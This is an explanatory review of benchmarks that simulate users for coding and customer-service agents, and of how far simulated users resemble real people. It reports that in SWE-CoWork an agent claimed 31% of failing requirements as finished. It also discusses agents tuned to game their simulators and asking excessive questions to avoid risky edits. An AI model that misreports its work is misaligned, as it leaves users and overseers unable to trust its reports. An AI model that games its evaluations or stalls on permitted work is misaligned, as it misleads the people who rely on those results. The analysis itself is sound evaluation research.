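New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but only about 45% of users' messages. Users also asked agents to explain code, plan changes, review work and run commands, and switched between these requests within a session. A language model sorted the messages into 16 types. Three language models agreed on only 76% of labels on average, and nobody checked their accuracy against human labels, so the shares are approximate.

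A fixed prompt may imitate the single-message sessions reasonably well, though not their wording. First messages averaged 31 words, while SWE-Bench Pro supplies a list of requirements.

Slinko and colleagues propose SWE-TaskFlow, a method for reshaping an existing benchmark to resemble recorded sessions. It changes only the messages, not the project, the requested change or the final tests. A language model splits the request into three messages without adding or dropping requirements. The method can also insert questions about how the project's code works. Each question has a hidden reference answer, and a script must first confirm that the project contains the evidence for that answer.

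To decide how many questions to insert and where, the researchers compare the benchmark with the recorded sessions on session length (L), types of request (T) and transitions from one type to the next (R):

alignment = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

Each S ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (exact match). Splitting the requests gives S values of 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582, for an alignment of 59.6. Adding questions raises the alignment to 77.8. The original benchmark has an alignment of zero because all its sessions have one message and the target sessions have at least three.

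In a pilot with four models on 700 tasks, splitting the request roughly doubled the cost of running the agent, an increase that pass rates alone would not show. Some models solved more tasks and others solved fewer, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers ran no significance tests, so splitting the request could still have a small effect on success.

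The pilot provides little evidence about clarification, because the messages were fixed before the agent began. The agent received every requirement whether or not it asked, and nobody objected to a bad edit.

Matching a benchmark to one product's users also makes it less representative of another product's users. Slinko and colleagues found visibly different mixes of requests in three public collections of sessions, one of which was dominated by requests to run commands. They conclude that designers should name the users they want to imitate. They also recommend separate tests for rare but serious requests, such as destructive commands, because a benchmark that matched the usual mix would contain hardly any.

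### When the user holds back requirements

A simulated user who responds to the agent can make a task much harder. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same tasks with a full specification and with a simulated user who revealed requirements gradually, using the same grader for both. The best models solved roughly 50% of the fully specified tasks but only 25% to 27% of the interactive ones, where they also used more steps and far more text.

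This seems to conflict with the SWE-TaskFlow pilot, where splitting the request had no stable effect on success. One likely reason is that each SWE-TaskFlow message is a complete instruction, whereas SWE-INTERACT begins with an underspecified request. An agent may then build the wrong thing and have to undo it. The simulator could also account for part of the fall, because the agent still fails the test if the simulated user words a requirement badly or leaves it out.

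*When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) re-evaluated code models with interactive feedback instead of a single prompt. King and Flanigan (2026) later found with their benchmark, Dialogue SWE-Bench, that better coding models are not always better at solving problems through dialogue. This matters to a buyer because it can change how models rank, whereas a lower score for every model wouldn't matter much if the ranking stayed the same.

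*SWE-Touch* tests how an agent handles interruption by changing the project's files while the agent is working, as a user might. The agent has to notice the edit, reconcile it with its own work and check the affected code again. *SWE-Touch* reports that current models largely lack these abilities.

### A simulated software company

At work, several people may each know part of what a program should do. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 101 assignments, each in a different real project and with 26 simulated colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to find the other requirements by consulting colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict, before changing the code.

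Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that, on average, six colleagues hold the important requirements for an assignment, and the agent has eight hours. The reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files, compared with the 107 lines typical of SWE-Bench Pro.

The two leading models passed about 63% of the target tests (those that should go from failing to passing) but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. The completion rate is much lower because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. For example, an agent with an independent 63% chance of meeting each of five requirements would meet all five only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵).

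Independent failures explain only part of the result. When Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, the share of target tests it passed rose to about 79%, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at 8. If failures were independent, the completion rate in the five-requirement example would triple, to 0.79⁵, or about 31%. Most assignments apparently contain something GPT-6 Astra can't do even when it knows the requirements. Over-strict tests could produce the same pattern, since one unfair test is enough to make an assignment impossible to complete.

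On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen reports that in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the agent knew the requirement.

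The agent also reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of these (31%) failed their tests. These inaccurate reports may matter more to a user than the low completion rate. A program with two-thirds of its features working can be a good start if the agent says which third is missing, but if it says everything is done, someone has to recheck all of it. Neither the 63% nor the 8% measures whether the agent reported unfinished work accurately.

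*Harder Than the Task* (2026) makes a related point about benchmarks set in organisations. If a task requires a manager's approval and the benchmark scores only overall success, a failure could mean that the agent never asked for approval or that it made an unrelated mistake. Lei and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by tracking each requirement through the run. However, their detailed analysis covers only Claude Opus 5.5, and they used another model to classify its behaviour.

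### Office work and customer service

Success rates can be much higher outside coding. *ORGWorld* (2026) places agents in 56 simulated companies for one nine-hour workday each, with 15 simulated colleagues and nine business systems. The agent has routine duties and a project with parts only colleagues can complete, and new events keep arriving. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The top two are only eight workdays apart, so the gap is weak evidence of which would do better on a different set of workdays.

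τ-bench, a widely used test from 2024, covers customer service for an airline and a shop. A simulated customer receives instructions such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and changes them, following the company's policies. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and gives 1 or 0. This score depends only on the outcome, so a customer who had to repeat every detail three times counts the same as one who didn't.

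### Whether simulated users behave like people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people. Three people attempted each of 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers compared these conversations with those of 31 models playing the customer.

The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people. They supplied more details at once, pushed back less and were far more polite. About 29% of the people's messages were short, against 1% of those from GPT-4o. To compare such habits, the researchers used a similarity score:

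similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

About 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, so the similarity score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Because the score compares only overall rates, a simulator could get 100 by making every customer polite in 15.3% of messages, although real customers vary.

The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines habits, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and four models trained specially to imitate people did worse than the best general ones. In a small experiment, the researchers told GPT-5-mini how people had behaved. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

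The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". A company that relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would overestimate the agent's success with these people by about 14 conversations in every hundred.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. The simulations overestimated the agent on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score wouldn't correct the error. Swapping one simulator for another changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, enough to reverse many leaderboard positions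 if companies chose their own simulators. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

People's ratings also differed from the automatic score. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations with a score of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a score of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people weren't necessarily right. A customer may be delighted by a refund that breaks the company's rules, or believe that a booking has changed when it hasn't. The participants were also role-playing, with no money of their own at stake, and later audits found faults in this version of τ-bench. But the score evidently can't substitute for the customer's view, and neither can a model's ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and its ratings for willingness to use the agent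 again were also higher.

Zhou and colleagues point out that these results may not carry over to programming. Real programmers may give vaguer instructions than simulated ones, which would make the agent's job harder. Real programmers can also fix a small mistake themselves, which would make it easier.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce. For coding, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses 89 recorded sessions to test several simulators that all run on the same model, so that differences in the results come from the simulators' design. Every session includes at least one moment when the user pushed back, because the researchers need such moments to test how a simulator reacts. The sessions therefore exclude users who accepted everything and those who gave up without complaining.

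### Cost, repeatability and training against the simulator

With three people on each of 165 tasks, testing one agent took 495 conversations. Testing ten agents the same way would take nearly 5,000, and each new model would need another 495. Long coding tasks are even harder to test with people. If people played the colleagues in SWE-CoWork, they might have to be available for up to 808 hours to test a single model once. RealHumanEval kept its sessions to 35 minutes, which made human testing practical but ruled out tasks this long.

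Simulated users are cheaper than real ones and always available, but they react to what the agent does, so two runs of the same task can involve different messages. SWE-TaskFlow uses fixed messages, which allow an exact replay and a fair comparison between models, but its user never reacts to the agent. Slinko and colleagues suggest using a fixed set as the core of an evaluation and adding smaller reactive tests for particular abilities.

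Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. This check will catch only large errors. With 50 human conversations per agent and a success rate near 60%, the standard error is about 7 points for each agent and 10 for the difference between two agents, so an agent that is truly five points better would often score lower.

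Developers could also tune a model to the simulator, on purpose or by training on similar conversations. If the simulated user volunteers every detail, the agent has no reason to learn to ask questions. If the simulator answers any number of questions without complaint, the agent may learn to ask about everything, much as Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. A penalty for each question would discourage this, but the designers would have to guess how much real users mind being asked. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which presents a set of 100 workplace tasks, warns that its simulated coworkers may be more patient than people.

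The comparisons with people don't show that such tuning has happened. Zhou and colleagues kept the agent fixed while they changed the user, so they found a validity gap in which success rates were high because the simulated customers were easy, not because the agent had been trained to suit them. To look for a Goodhart effect, researchers could test an agent before and after training it with one simulator, using that simulator, a different one and people. If the agent improved only with the simulator it trained on, it would have learned that simulator's habits. If it improved with both simulators but not with people, it might have learned something the simulators share, such as their politeness or their full answers, and adding a third simulator probably wouldn't reveal the problem.
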